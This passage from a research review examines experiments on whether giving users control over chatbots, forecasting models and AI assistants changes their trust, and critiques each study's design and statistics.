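Hennekeuser and colleagues' four trust items have almost the opposite emphasis. Two are about whether the chatbot might harm or exploit the user, two are about trust in general, and none is about skill. So the two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, even though Honeycutt and colleagues report that control lowered trust and Hennekeuser and colleagues report no clear effect.

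The Human-Computer Trust Scale covers both competence and benevolence, but opposite changes in the two can cancel out in the overall average. For example, if correcting a draft lowered a traveller's answers to the two competence items by 0.6 points each and raised their answers to the three benevolence items by 0.4 each, the total would not change.

The average also includes two statements about risk, which researchers reverse so that less risk counts as more trust. A traveller might answer 3 to the other seven statements and agree with both statements about risk. If the company then introduces free cancellation and the traveller disagrees with both, the trust score rises from 2.78 to 3.22, although the traveller thinks no better of the assistant. Degachi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the risk statements, and they reported benevolence and competence separately.

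Beltrão and colleagues propose ranges for interpreting the average score: 2.30 or less suggests too little trust, and 3.61 or more suggests too much. They based these on surveys of 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition in policing or payments. They compared people's scores with their descriptions of their own trust, and took "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. This is a doubtful way to judge whether trust is appropriate, because a score of 3.8 is too high only if the system doesn't deserve that much trust, and the questionnaire doesn't measure how well the system works. Beltrão and colleagues describe the ranges as a starting point that needs interpretation in context.

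Newer questionnaires may be better. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) introduces a 16-item scale for people without expertise in AI. But each new scale makes it harder to compare new results with old ones.

### Did participants notice the control?

A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed the difference the experimenter tried to create. If a study without one finds no effect on trust, control may have made no difference, or participants may not have realized they had control.

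To check whether their manipulation of user control worked, Degachi and colleagues compared perceived control between 12 people who could only accept or reject goals and 11 who could also correct them. The Bayes factor was 0.985, which means the data were about equally likely whether correcting goals raised perceived control or made no difference. The check therefore left open whether the manipulation worked. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's frequent misunderstandings affected people's sense of control too strongly for the correction feature to matter much.

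Hennekeuser and colleagues report no separate check. Participants' autonomy ratings did not differ clearly between the two versions. They may have overlooked the approval step, or noticed it without feeling freer. They may also have felt more in control of the chatbot in a way that statements about "the tasks" didn't capture.

In Yu and Blackwell's experiments, people reported more control over the pace when they had more, but Yu and Blackwell used this one rating both to check that the manipulation had worked and as evidence that it affects the sense of control. Their second experiment added a less direct measure. Participants listened to beeps while watching a clock hand, then reported where the hand had been at the last beep. Yu (2019) explains in *Effects of timing on users' perceived control when interacting with intelligent systems* that people tend to perceive the result of their own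 action as happening sooner than it did. Errors in the reported time can therefore be a clue to whether someone felt responsible for the sound. This measure avoids the problem of wording, but it seems hard to apply to a task like booking a hotel.

A check for the travel assistant needs two questions. "Could you change the booking before the assistant made it?" tests whether the traveller noticed the approval step, and "How much influence did you have over the booking?" tests whether the step made them feel in control. Asking both after the questions about trust is safer, since asking them earlier could reveal the study's purpose.

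### When more than control changes

A confirmation request gives the user a veto, but it also shows what the system is about to do, takes effort, slows the interaction and may prevent mistakes. Any of these could affect trust.

In Hennekeuser and colleagues' experiment, the version of the chatbot that asked for approval before filing a request also listed the details it had gathered. If that version had earned more trust, the reason might have been transparency rather than control. The researchers could have separated the two by showing everyone the same list, with one group asked to approve it before the chatbot filed the request and the other seeing it immediately afterwards. The approval step may also have improved the chatbot's results, because the chatbot ran on a small language model that scored only 55% on a test of calling functions correctly.

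Honeycutt and colleagues' two groups differed in even more ways. The people who could make corrections also did more work, waited between rounds and read that the system would learn from them. The researchers suggest that correcting errors made the errors more memorable, and that some people may have found the work a nuisance. The design can't separate these explanations. Adding groups could help, such as one that draws boxes without being told that the system will learn, and one that waits without drawing anything.

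Delay is an especially difficult problem because it may raise or lower trust. Yu describes research in which people preferred to wait up to 15 seconds for a flight-search website that displayed its progress, even though an instant search gave identical results, possibly because the wait made the website seem to work harder. But *Timing Matters*, a study of 30 people by Sena, Lima and Paradeda, found that immediate feedback produced more trust than delayed feedback. If a confirmation request adds ten seconds to a booking, the delay could therefore change trust regardless of any effect of control. An experimenter can account for this by making both groups wait equally long.

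### Does perceived control explain the effect?

Suppose an experiment avoids these problems and finds that a confirmation request raises trust by 0.3 points. The researchers may still want to know whether trust rose because travellers felt in control. Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through another variable, in this case perceived control.

The researchers first estimate how much the confirmation request raises perceived control, say by 0.5 points. They then compare travellers who used the same version of the assistant and find that each extra point of perceived control goes with 0.4 more points of trust. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 gives 0.2, so on this account 0.2 of the 0.3-point increase in trust came through perceived control and the other 0.1 came some other way.

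The estimated effect of perceived control on trust (0.4) is the weak part of the study. The confirmation request was randomly assigned, which supports the claim that it increased perceived control. But perceived control itself was only measured, and travellers who felt more of it may have differed in other ways. People who like AI may report more control and more trust, while a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding someone may lower both. People may also feel more in charge because they already trust the system. In each of these cases, the analysis could attribute to perceived control an effect it didn't have.

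Degachi and colleagues had the same difficulty, though they didn't run a mediation analysis. When their manipulation check failed, they stopped comparing the two groups and instead correlated perceived control with trust across all participants with complete answers. They acknowledge that they can't attribute changes in trust to the correction feature, but they still conclude that perceived control had a positive impact on benevolence, which a correlation can't establish.

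A stronger design would vary perceived control while keeping real control the same. For example, every traveller could have the same approval button, but half could first use it to stop a bad booking on a practice trip. If those travellers felt more in control and also trusted the assistant more, perceived control would be a more convincing explanation for the difference in trust. Both groups would need to learn the same things about the assistant's mistakes, perhaps by having the other half watch a recording of a practice trip.

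### What a good test needs

For the travel assistant, a good test would randomly assign people to a version that books at once or one that asks first, and run both during the same weeks. Both groups would see the same summaries and wait the same amount of time. The researchers would check whether people noticed the control and felt they had it, and ask separately about the assistant's competence and benevolence. They would also need enough participants. Degachi and colleagues had 35, and estimate that 154 to 216 would have been best for detecting a medium-sized effect.

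Researchers should also know how often the assistant is wrong, because otherwise they can't tell whether a fall in trust is justified. In the study by Honeycutt and colleagues, every participant saw errors in 18 of the 90 photographs, so the researchers could compare people's estimates of the system's accuracy with its true accuracy.

Studies should measure behaviour as well as collect ratings. Honeycutt and colleagues mention earlier studies that counted how often people agreed with a system, including when it was wrong. In the travel test, participants could plan a second trip and choose whether to hand it to the assistant or book it themselves. Some should make this choice with the approval step still in place and others after the researchers have removed it, to test whether people rely on the assistant because they trust it or only because they can approve its decisions.

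The choice also has to carry some risk. The people who played Anna Schneider had no real trip at stake, and each received two euros for completing the study. Degachi and colleagues got closer to real vulnerability by asking students about burnout, although they didn't screen participants for it. A travel experiment could give each person a 20-euro bonus and deduct money for a wrong date or an overpriced room. Giving some participants a smaller bonus with smaller deductions could also show whether people keep more control when they have more to lose.

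## Experiments on changing and correcting the output of algorithms

The claim that control wins people over is older than today's chatbots. The best-known evidence for it comes from experiments in which people used a statistical model to predict students' test scores. The lesson for managers in *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with two of the researchers, is that people are more likely to use a model if they have some control over it. Whether control also makes them trust the model more is a separate question.

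These older experiments used systems that produced a number, a label or a box on a photograph, and people could not talk to them. They still matter because they found that control had a large effect on what people did and, in one case, that it lowered trust.

The test-score experiments were a response to algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it is imperfect, even when it does better than a person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes the researchers' findings from a year earlier. Most participants who had not seen an algorithm perform were happy to rely on it completely. Those who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even if they had also seen that the algorithm's forecasts were better.

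The idea of algorithm aversion spread quickly, and perhaps too far. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that business articles were soon advising leaders on how to overcome aversion, while millions of people relied on Google Search and Netflix. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had members of the US public and cadets at the West Point military academy identify aircraft with an algorithm's advice. About 45% of each group rejected correct advice, which was more common than accepting wrong advice. People do show aversion to algorithms, but it depends on the task and on what they have seen the algorithm do.

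### Adjusting a forecast

In the first of their three main studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to estimate how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They told everyone that a statistical model making the same estimates was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned up to five dollars for accuracy. Before starting, most of them had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count.

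Only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. The people with more control also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

The second study varied how much 816 online participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, respectively. This fits poorly with the theory that control works by leaving people with less to lose. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles does little to reduce an average error of 17.5, and under the payment rule it could add at most ten cents to the bonus. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control and cared much less about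 how much, but note that a limit of 1 or 20 percentiles might have given a different result.

Some increase was predictable, because people can leave an adjustable model's forecasts alone and get everything the fixed model offers. They may therefore choose it more often without thinking any better of it. The preference for adjustable forecasts also isn't specific to algorithms. In a further study with 2,014 people, the option to adjust raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

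The third study comes closest to measuring trust. In it, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, then rated the method before learning how they had done. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts were clearly more satisfied than those who had to accept them. They were only slightly more confident that the method had performed well, and that difference could easily have been due to chance.

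Participants then learned their average error and picked a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% now chose to use it unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change it. Those who had been able to adjust it also rated its accuracy more favourably relative to their own. This suggests that control builds trust, although the groups also differed in what they had learned about their own accuracy. Participants who could not change the model had made no forecasts themselves, so they never found out how badly they would have done. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why they preferred their own judgment.

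In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who could change them freely, and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. Relying more on the model helped because its forecasts were more accurate than people's. With a worse model, or with forecasters who had useful information missing from the model, tight limits on adjustments could have made the forecasts less accurate.

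A later study found the same effect on choice. In the preregistered study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. The charts made no clear difference to people's choices, though the study was too small to detect a minor effect. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that a tangible sense of control may matter more than seeing how a model works. However, their main outcomes were choice and accuracy, so the study shows an effect of objective control but not whether participants felt more in control.

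### Choosing how the algorithm works

People can also influence how an algorithm reaches its answer, which *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) calls process control. Participants could choose which facts the model used, or which type of algorithm the researchers trained on the data. Outcome control lets people influence how the finished prediction is used in the decision, as in the test-score experiments. In research on fair procedures, "process control" means voice instead.

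A travel assistant could offer both process control and outcome control. Travellers use process control when they tell it to rank hotels by distance rather than price, and outcome control when they replace the hotel it picked.

Cheng and Chouldechova had problems reproducing the earlier findings on outcome control and only partly confirmed them. Choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion, but choosing the input facts didn't. Process and outcome control together worked no better than either alone. This result and the finding that 2 percentiles of adjustment did as much as 10 suggest that once people have some control, more of it adds little. It's harder to explain why choosing the algorithm helped and choosing the facts didn't, since most people probably know more about which facts matter for a prediction than about types of algorithm.

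### Correcting mistakes that anyone can see

A forecaster who changes a prediction from 60 to 65 doesn't yet know whether the model was wrong, but the mistakes were obvious in the face-finding experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues. Only some of the 153 participants corrected the wrong boxes. All of them saw errors in 18 of the 90 photographs, but at different times. The system's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

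The researchers expected people who corrected the system to trust it more if it then improved and less if it didn't, much as employees respond to a manager who heeds or ignores their views. Instead, people who made corrections trusted it less than those who didn't, whether or not it improved (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < .01). The difference was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's ratings.

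Participants noticed whether the system was getting better. Among those who made corrections, people who saw it improve agreed more strongly that it was using their input than people who saw no change. This doesn't seem to have restored their trust, but each of the six groups had only about 25 people, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

Participants who made corrections also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy, even though both groups saw the same number of errors and judged every photograph. This fits the researchers' suggestion that correcting errors makes them more memorable, but they did not test participants' memory.

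*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, published by the same researchers in July 2026, investigates when this happens. The first experiment repeated the face-finding task with 107 people and a constant accuracy of 80%. It separated whether people corrected the boxes from whether they believed the system would learn from their answers, which the original experiment had combined. The researchers reused data from 2020 for two of the four groups, so the test is only partly new.

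The paper summarises the result as lower trust and lower perceived accuracy among people who made repairs, but the difference in trust was not statistically significant, and the difference in estimated accuracy just missed the usual threshold. The clearest result is that people who repaired boxes gave more negative ratings of how the system had changed over the three rounds, although it had not changed. Believing that the system would learn made no clear difference to any of these ratings.

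The second and third experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used software that sorted passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Some participants gave the system no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also edited the list. The choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the position of a face. Neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed clearly between the groups. In both experiments, people thought the system was improving, although its accuracy never changed.

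The researchers conclude that making corrections harms people's view of a system when answers are objectively right or wrong, but not when feedback is a matter of opinion. This is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it for trust. Trust didn't drop significantly in the new face-finding experiment either, so the contrast depends on the 2020 result. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as the list of words that gave people some insight into the system's reasoning. The researchers note that they never varied subjectivity within a single experiment.

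*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) also provides evidence against this explanation. Participants tested software that sorted emails into hockey and baseball, a task with little room for opinion. When the model was weak, getting 15 of 20 emails right, both people who could correct its labels and people who could tell it which words to look for trusted it more than people who could give no feedback. However, the second group also rated the model as less able to tell the two sports apart.

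The wording of the questions may explain how people could trust a model more but think it less accurate. The trust item, "I would trust this model to correctly categorize my boss's emails", is about the future, and the researchers had said that the model would learn from the feedback afterwards. About 76% of those who suggested words expected it to improve, compared with 47% of those who gave no feedback. People may therefore have been rating the better model they thought they were helping to build. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether their system "performs reliably", which is closer to asking about its record so far.

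With a stronger model, which got 18 of the 20 emails right, feedback had no overall effect on trust. But people who had to suggest words without seeing the model's own words trusted the model less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation. People may find it pointless to help a system that makes few mistakes when they don't know how it works.

### Settings that do nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, used social media feeds to test whether a fake control can work as well as a real one. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often took responsibility for the mismatch, even when the setting produced random results.

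*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker effect than the earlier study. The researchers gave 762 US adults a Twitter feed to browse for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a similar slider that shuffled the posts at random, and others had no slider. In the earlier study, the fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues estimated the largest difference between any two of their groups at about 0.13 points.

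They suggest that the original fake slider may have been useful. The feed in that study showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones, whereas people in the later study could keep scrolling. If it was useful, the earlier participants were partly responding to a real benefit.

Fewer than a third of the people with a fake slider used it. Those who did tended to feel slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, while having a slider but not using it had no effect on satisfaction. But people chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may already have differed from the rest. Both studies focused on satisfaction, and people can enjoy a minute of browsing without trusting the system much.

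### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating four outcomes as one. A dash in the table means the outcome was not one of the study's main measures.

| Study | What people could do | Willingness to use | Satisfaction | Reported trust | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Adjust forecasts | Much higher | Higher | Confidence in the method about the same | Model rated better relative to oneself |
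| Bohlen and colleagues | Adjust forecasts | Higher | – | – | – |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | Repair boxes | – | – | Lower | Lower |
| *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, faces | Repair boxes | – | – | No clear change | Just short of a clear drop |
| *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, text | Correct subjects, edit words | – | – | No clear change | No clear change |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Correct labels or suggest words | Higher when suggesting words | Less frustration | Higher | Lower when suggesting words |
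| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | Correct labels or suggest words | No clear change | No clear change | Lower when suggesting words without an explanation | No clear change |
| Hsu and colleagues | Move a slider | – | Slightly higher at most | – | – |

The two best-known results, more use in the forecasting experiments and less trust in the face-finding one, are compatible. A person can think that a system makes many mistakes and still prefer to use it because they can fix those mistakes. The people looking for faces could not choose to work without the system, so nobody knows whether they would have rejected it. The forecasters in the first two studies chose whether to use the model before they had any experience of it.

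*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* lists the forecasting experiments among studies that found "an increase in trust and usage rates", although the experiments' strongest results are about choice and satisfaction.

However, some of the disagreement is real. Feedback lowered trust in the face-finding experiment but raised it in the email experiment with the weak model, even though people in both saw obvious errors and believed the system would learn from them. The difference could be due to the wording of the trust questions, the work needed to make a correction, or how much help the system seemed to need. No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly.

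### What does not carry over to conversation

Users usually have less objective control over a conversational system than the forecasters had, because they rely on the system to interpret their corrections. A forecaster who typed 65 got a forecast of 65, but a traveller who asks an assistant for "somewhere quieter" may get a quiet hotel an hour from the office. A misunderstood correction also gives the user another mistake to remember.

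The forecasting model also didn't save participants any work. In the first two studies, they entered their own estimate for every student, even if they had chosen the model and couldn't change its forecasts. With a travel assistant, users have to weigh being able to adjust the result against not having to look at it.

The forecasters knew the model's average error before they chose it, and every error could be measured on a single scale. Travellers rarely have such a figure, and changes to an itinerary can't be limited to "10 percentiles", because moving a flight by a day also changes the hotel and the cost. It is therefore unclear what would count as a small amount of control in a conversation, or whether people would be as content with it.

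The studies also leave most of benevolence untested. A model that predicts test scores has no incentive to estimate high or low, unlike an assistant that earns commission. Letting the traveller change the hotel could increase or reduce suspicion about the assistant's incentives, and experiments with forecasts and photographs can't show which.

Finally, a conversation involves both kinds of error that these experiments studied separately. A wrong date in a draft booking is like a missed face, because the traveller sees it at once and has to fix it. A poor choice of hotel is more like a bad forecast, because the traveller finds out only on arrival. If the older results apply, being able to change the hotel should make people more willing to use the assistant, while having to fix the date should make them think less of it, and the same confirmation request could have both effects.

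## Experiments with chatbots that advise and recommend

When a chatbot recommends songs or talks someone through a stressful week, the user always decides whether to act on its advice. Experiments with such chatbots therefore vary how much people can shape the advice itself. Some change who leads the conversation, some let people adjust how the chatbot behaves, and one let them correct its suggestions.

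Chatbots can also misunderstand what people type in their own words, a problem that the forecasting and photograph experiments avoided. Such misunderstandings happened often before large language models. Three of the five experiments below used chatbots from that period or were published before such models became common.

### Who leads the search

Cai, Jin and Chen (2022), in *Impacts of Personal Characteristics on User Trust in Conversational Recommender Systems*, had 148 people look for songs with a music chatbot. One version only answered requests, such as "I want higher tempo". The other also made suggestions, for example by asking whether the person would like something slower than the last song. It did so after someone skipped three songs in a row or listened to five, or when they pressed a "Let bot suggest" button. Both versions ran on DialogFlow, a Google service that, in its classic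 form, matches each message to one of the requests a chatbot's developers have prepared for.

People could ignore the suggestions and ask for anything they could have asked for in the other version, so they lost no control. The experiment therefore tests whether people mind a chatbot that makes unprompted suggestions, but not what happens when they lose control.

Cai and colleagues report that the suggestions had no general effect on trust, but that their effect depended on personality. Among people who received suggestions, those who scored higher on conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and organized, trusted the chatbot more (*r* = 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among people who had to lead the search themselves, conscientiousness made no clear difference. The researchers think that careful people like to compare more options before they choose.

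This result needs replication. Cai and colleagues paired each of seven personal characteristics with the chatbot version and with task difficulty, and tested each pair on five ratings. Eight of these 70 tests were significant, but three or four would probably look significant by chance alone. The pattern for conscientiousness and suggestions appeared in three of the five ratings, which makes it more believable, although someone who likes a chatbot will probably rate it highly on all three.

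Knowledge of the subject may matter too. People who knew less about music thought the recommendations were better when the chatbot made suggestions. By the same logic, an assistant that proposes a district in Lisbon may please a first-time visitor but annoy someone who used to live there.

The experiment provides less evidence about perceived control, because the researchers combined participants' ratings of the statement "I felt in control of modifying my taste using this music chatbot" with their ratings of four others, such as whether the chatbot was easy to understand. The combined score was more closely related to trust than recommendation quality was. Feeling in control may have contributed to this, but so may being understood.

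The master's thesis *The Influence of Conversational Recommender Systems on User Trust* (Modre, 2025) measured perceived control separately. Modre expected people to feel more in control when they could discuss what they wanted, and to trust the system more as a result. In the experiment, 144 people imagined they needed a washing machine and looked for one on a copy of an Austrian price-comparison website. About half set filters for price, load and energy use by hand. The others answered questions from a chatbot, which set the filters for them.

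The chatbot users rated their sense of control at 3.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.09 for those who set the filters themselves. But the two groups trusted their systems almost equally, at 3.89 and 3.88. Some chatbot users complained that the chatbot stuck to its own list of questions, didn't answer theirs and left them little room to take the initiative, which helps explain the lower rating for control.

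Modre also ran a mediation analysis. Using the chatbot lowered perceived control by 0.49 points, but each point of perceived control was associated with only 0.06 more points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.03 points of trust, too small to distinguish from zero. How well people felt they understood how the system worked was a much better predictor, and trust was 0.40 points higher for each point of understanding.

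This is evidence against the link from perceived control to trust, but it calls for caution. The analysis compared people with the same level of understanding. If setting the filters by hand helps people to understand the website, some of the benefit of control would show up as a benefit of understanding. Modre also measured each belief with a single statement, and excluded chatbot users whose conversation set no filters. That rule may have removed the people for whom the chatbot worked worst, making the chatbot look more trustworthy than it was.

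Among the 100 participants whose clicks Modre could analyse, nearly everyone chose a washing machine (44 of 45 with manual filters and 53 of 55 with the chatbot), so the experiment can't show whether control changed what people did. Participants weren't spending real money, so they had little reason to leave without choosing one.

### Adjusting how the chatbot behaves

Giving users control over a chatbot's behaviour had a better result in an experiment with 176 participants by Benke, Gnewuch and Maedche, *Understanding the impact of control levels over emotion-aware chatbots*. Emotion-aware chatbots try to detect how a person feels and respond to it. Higher levels of control increased participants' sense of autonomy and their trust, without significantly increasing mental effort. The researchers also identified four patterns in how people used the controls. The study predates ChatGPT, as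 the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announced the paper's acceptance in December 2021 (*Paper accepted for publication in the journal Computers in Human Behavior (CHB)*, 2021).

Of the five experiments, this one fits the designers' claim best, but it may be a favourable case. Many people would find it intrusive for software to comment on their mood, so a control that limits these comments removes a specific reason for distrust, which users of a washing-machine website don't have. The finding on effort is also weaker than it may sound, because an increase that isn't statistically significant could still be real.

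A newer experiment, reported in *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gave 60 people a chatbot that used a large language model, GPT-4.1. Eight sliders controlled its personality, including decency (from rude to gracious), vibrancy (from flat to dramatic) and neuroticism (from confident to anxious). Each person had three conversations, about coping with a deadline, a nightmare involving a giant talking sandwich, and leading a difficult team. They set all eight sliders beforehand and could then change one after each exchange.

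Participants' average trust score was 3.57 out of 5 before the conversations and 3.85 afterwards, an increase too consistent to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that using the system increased trust, but the first questionnaire asked about AI systems in general and the second asked about this chatbot. Someone may have a low opinion of AI in general and still think well of GPT-4.1.

Even a real increase might not be due to the sliders, because every participant had them. The researchers could have given some people a chatbot with a fixed personality. Better still, they could have asked everyone in advance what personality they wanted and given half of them that personality without sliders. This would have shown whether people value the control itself or just a chatbot that suits them.

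The sliders also gave participants less control than they appeared to. The software added the slider positions to the model's written instructions with each message, but the model might not follow them well. A quarter of the participants said that moving the sliders had little effect. The sliders also couldn't change other instructions, such as the researchers' instruction to withhold the complete answer until the last of six exchanges. One participant complained about how long it took to get an answer.

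Some of the sliders affected more than style. The highest setting for "subservience" told the model to obey fully and always agree, and the lowest allowed it to challenge the user. If people trust a chatbot more after telling it to agree with them, their trust is less appropriate than before, because the chatbot will also agree with their mistakes. Most participants didn't seem to want a chatbot that always agreed. The most common final settings combined high helpfulness with other traits, such as politeness, but not with high subservience.

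A chatbot's style can also influence how people judge their own situation. One participant said a harsh version of the chatbot was affecting how they saw their team and their ability to lead it. A travel assistant that sounds confident could similarly make a mediocre hotel seem like a good choice. Letting people adjust the tone gives them some protection, but only if they notice its influence.

### Correcting a chatbot's suggestions

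Degachi and colleagues studied control over the content of the advice. In their burnout experiment, only some participants could correct the goals that the chatbot, M, suggested. M first suggested a goal that didn't fit, then the one that fitted best, then another that didn't. Participants believed that M was working out their goals from the conversation, but the researchers had based the suggestions on a burnout questionnaire.

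M was built with Rasa, a toolkit for chatbots that sort each message into one of a set of intentions, and M often chose the wrong intention. Of the 109 people the researchers recruited, 35 submitted the final questionnaire, and 11 of those reported seeing at most one goal. The researchers simplified M partway through, which reduced the misunderstandings but didn't end them. By then they had recruited 19 people, 15 of them in the group that could correct goals. That group therefore used the earlier, worse version of M more, which could have cancelled out any benefit of being able to correct goals.

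The comparison between the groups gave a Bayes factor of 0.985. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if correcting goals raises perceived control / probability of the data if it makes no difference

Multiplying the odds a person gave before the study by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should give afterwards. Someone who began by thinking the feature had a 50% chance of working should lower that only slightly, to 49.6%, after seeing these data.

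This doesn't show that the feature is ineffective. A Bayes factor of 0.1 would have lowered the probability from 50% to about 9%, which would be fairly good evidence that being able to correct goals made no difference. A conventional significance test can hide this distinction, because "not significant" may mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. This study, with 23 people in the comparison, was too small.

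The study's trust results are correlations across the 33 people with complete answers, regardless of which version of M they used. The last column below shows the same calculation for each result, again starting from 50%.

| Question | Correlation | Bayes factor | Chance that the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did being able to correct goals raise perceived control? | – | 0.985 | 50% |
| Is perceived control related to benevolence? | 0.448 | 7.150 | 88% |
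| Is perceived control related to competence? | 0.291 | 1.232 | 55% |
| Is perceived control related to general trust? | 0.222 | 0.749 | 43% |

Only the result for benevolence gives much reason to change one's mind. A Bayes factor depends partly on how large an effect the researchers expect, but this one stayed in the range statisticians call moderate evidence for every expected effect size the researchers tried. It is evidence that people who felt more in control also thought M cared more about their welfare, but not that one caused the other.

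Participants liked the idea of correcting goals, although the study couldn't show that it gave them a greater sense of control. Of the 26 who gave an opinion, 20 wanted the feature or were glad to have it, often because it would make M more relevant to them. Only one called it too much trouble. Degachi and colleagues take this as a reason to include such features. That seems reasonable if the aim is to give people what they want, but their liking the feature doesn't show that they will trust the chatbot more.

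### Goodwill or skill?

According to *Mind the Style* (2026), a paper on how chatbots communicate, people judge others mainly on warmth, which includes benevolence, and competence. Degachi and colleagues expected people who felt more in control to see M as more benevolent but less competent. Asking for corrections could make a chatbot seem fair, but the corrections would draw attention to its mistakes, as Honeycutt and colleagues suggested for the photographs.

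The results support the first half of this prediction but not the second. The correlation with competence was weak but positive. Degachi and colleagues suggest that control may be related to trust mainly through benevolence, although they expect a stronger link with competence in a larger study.

The difference between the two correlations is too small to show that the link with benevolence is stronger. The researchers give a range of 0.08 to 0.63 for the true correlation with benevolence. A rough calculation for 33 people gives a range of about −0.06 to 0.58 for competence. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the link with competence could easily be just as strong. The similar wording in the two questionnaires, noted earlier, also biased the comparison towards benevolence.

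The link with benevolence also looks weaker once other attitudes are taken into account. Degachi and colleagues measured how close students felt to M, how human and usable it seemed, and what they thought of AI in general. When they considered all of these together, the Bayes factor for including perceived control as a predictor of benevolence fell to 0.745. The most probable model used only closeness. Students who felt close to M may have rated it highly on everything, including how much control it gave them.

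A model that combined perceived control with humanness and attitude to AI explained the ratings better than closeness alone, by a factor of about three. In that model, the link between control and benevolence depended on what people already thought of AI. Degachi and colleagues suggest that someone who distrusts AI may see a request for feedback as manipulation, while an enthusiast may give the chatbot undeserved credit. Both ideas are plausible, but the Bayes factor for this dependence was only 1.117, which is hardly any evidence for it.

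None of the other experiments reports separate results for competence and benevolence. Cai and colleagues measured several aspects of competence but not benevolence, which matters less for a music chatbot than for one that sells things. Modre asked only whether people trusted the system. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues used a questionnaire that covers both, with statements about whether AI systems work reliably and whether their developers care about users' well-being, but they report a single average for trust.

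User control plausibly improves a chatbot's perceived goodwill more than its perceived skill, but no experiment here establishes this. Tone sliders would be a poor test of it, because they let people make a chatbot sound kinder without changing whose interests it serves. For example, a shopping chatbot set to "gracious" can still recommend the washing machine with the highest commission.

A better test would use a control that requires the company to give something up. For instance, two groups could receive the same advice from a shopping chatbot, and then one group could get a button that deletes everything the company has learned about them. Everyone would then rate whether the chatbot serves their interests and whether it is good at finding products. If control mainly affects perceived goodwill, the button should raise the first rating and leave the second about the same.

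## Experiments with assistants that act for the user

When an assistant can file requests, send messages or move money, control includes being able to stop it before it acts. Four studies have measured people's trust in such assistants. In three, researchers randomly assigned people different amounts of control. In the fourth, students rated an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks using other software) after it had acted without asking.

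### Asking before every action

In the business-trip experiment by Hennekeuser and colleagues, one version of the chatbot filed the travel request on its own and the other waited for approval. Participants rated trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. Taken together, the five ratings differed between the two versions, though the result only just passed the usual significance threshold (p = .047). No rating differed clearly when tested separately. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 1.000 for both trust and autonomy, and the lowest was 0.213, for transparency.

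Both results can be right. The joint test looks for any weighted combination of the five ratings that separates the groups, so several small differences can add up to a detectable one. For example, asking for approval might make a chatbot seem slightly more transparent and slightly harder to use. But the researchers give no average ratings for the two groups, so it is unclear whether the approval step improved or worsened people's overall impression. The effect was also small, with the choice of version accounting for about 2.4% of the variation in the combination of ratings that best separated the groups.

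The approval step could still have had a modest effect on trust despite the adjusted p-value of 1.000, because the correction multiplies p-values, up to a maximum of 1. A large effect is unlikely, because each group had about 230 people, which gives a study a good chance of detecting a difference of around a quarter of a standard deviation before any correction.

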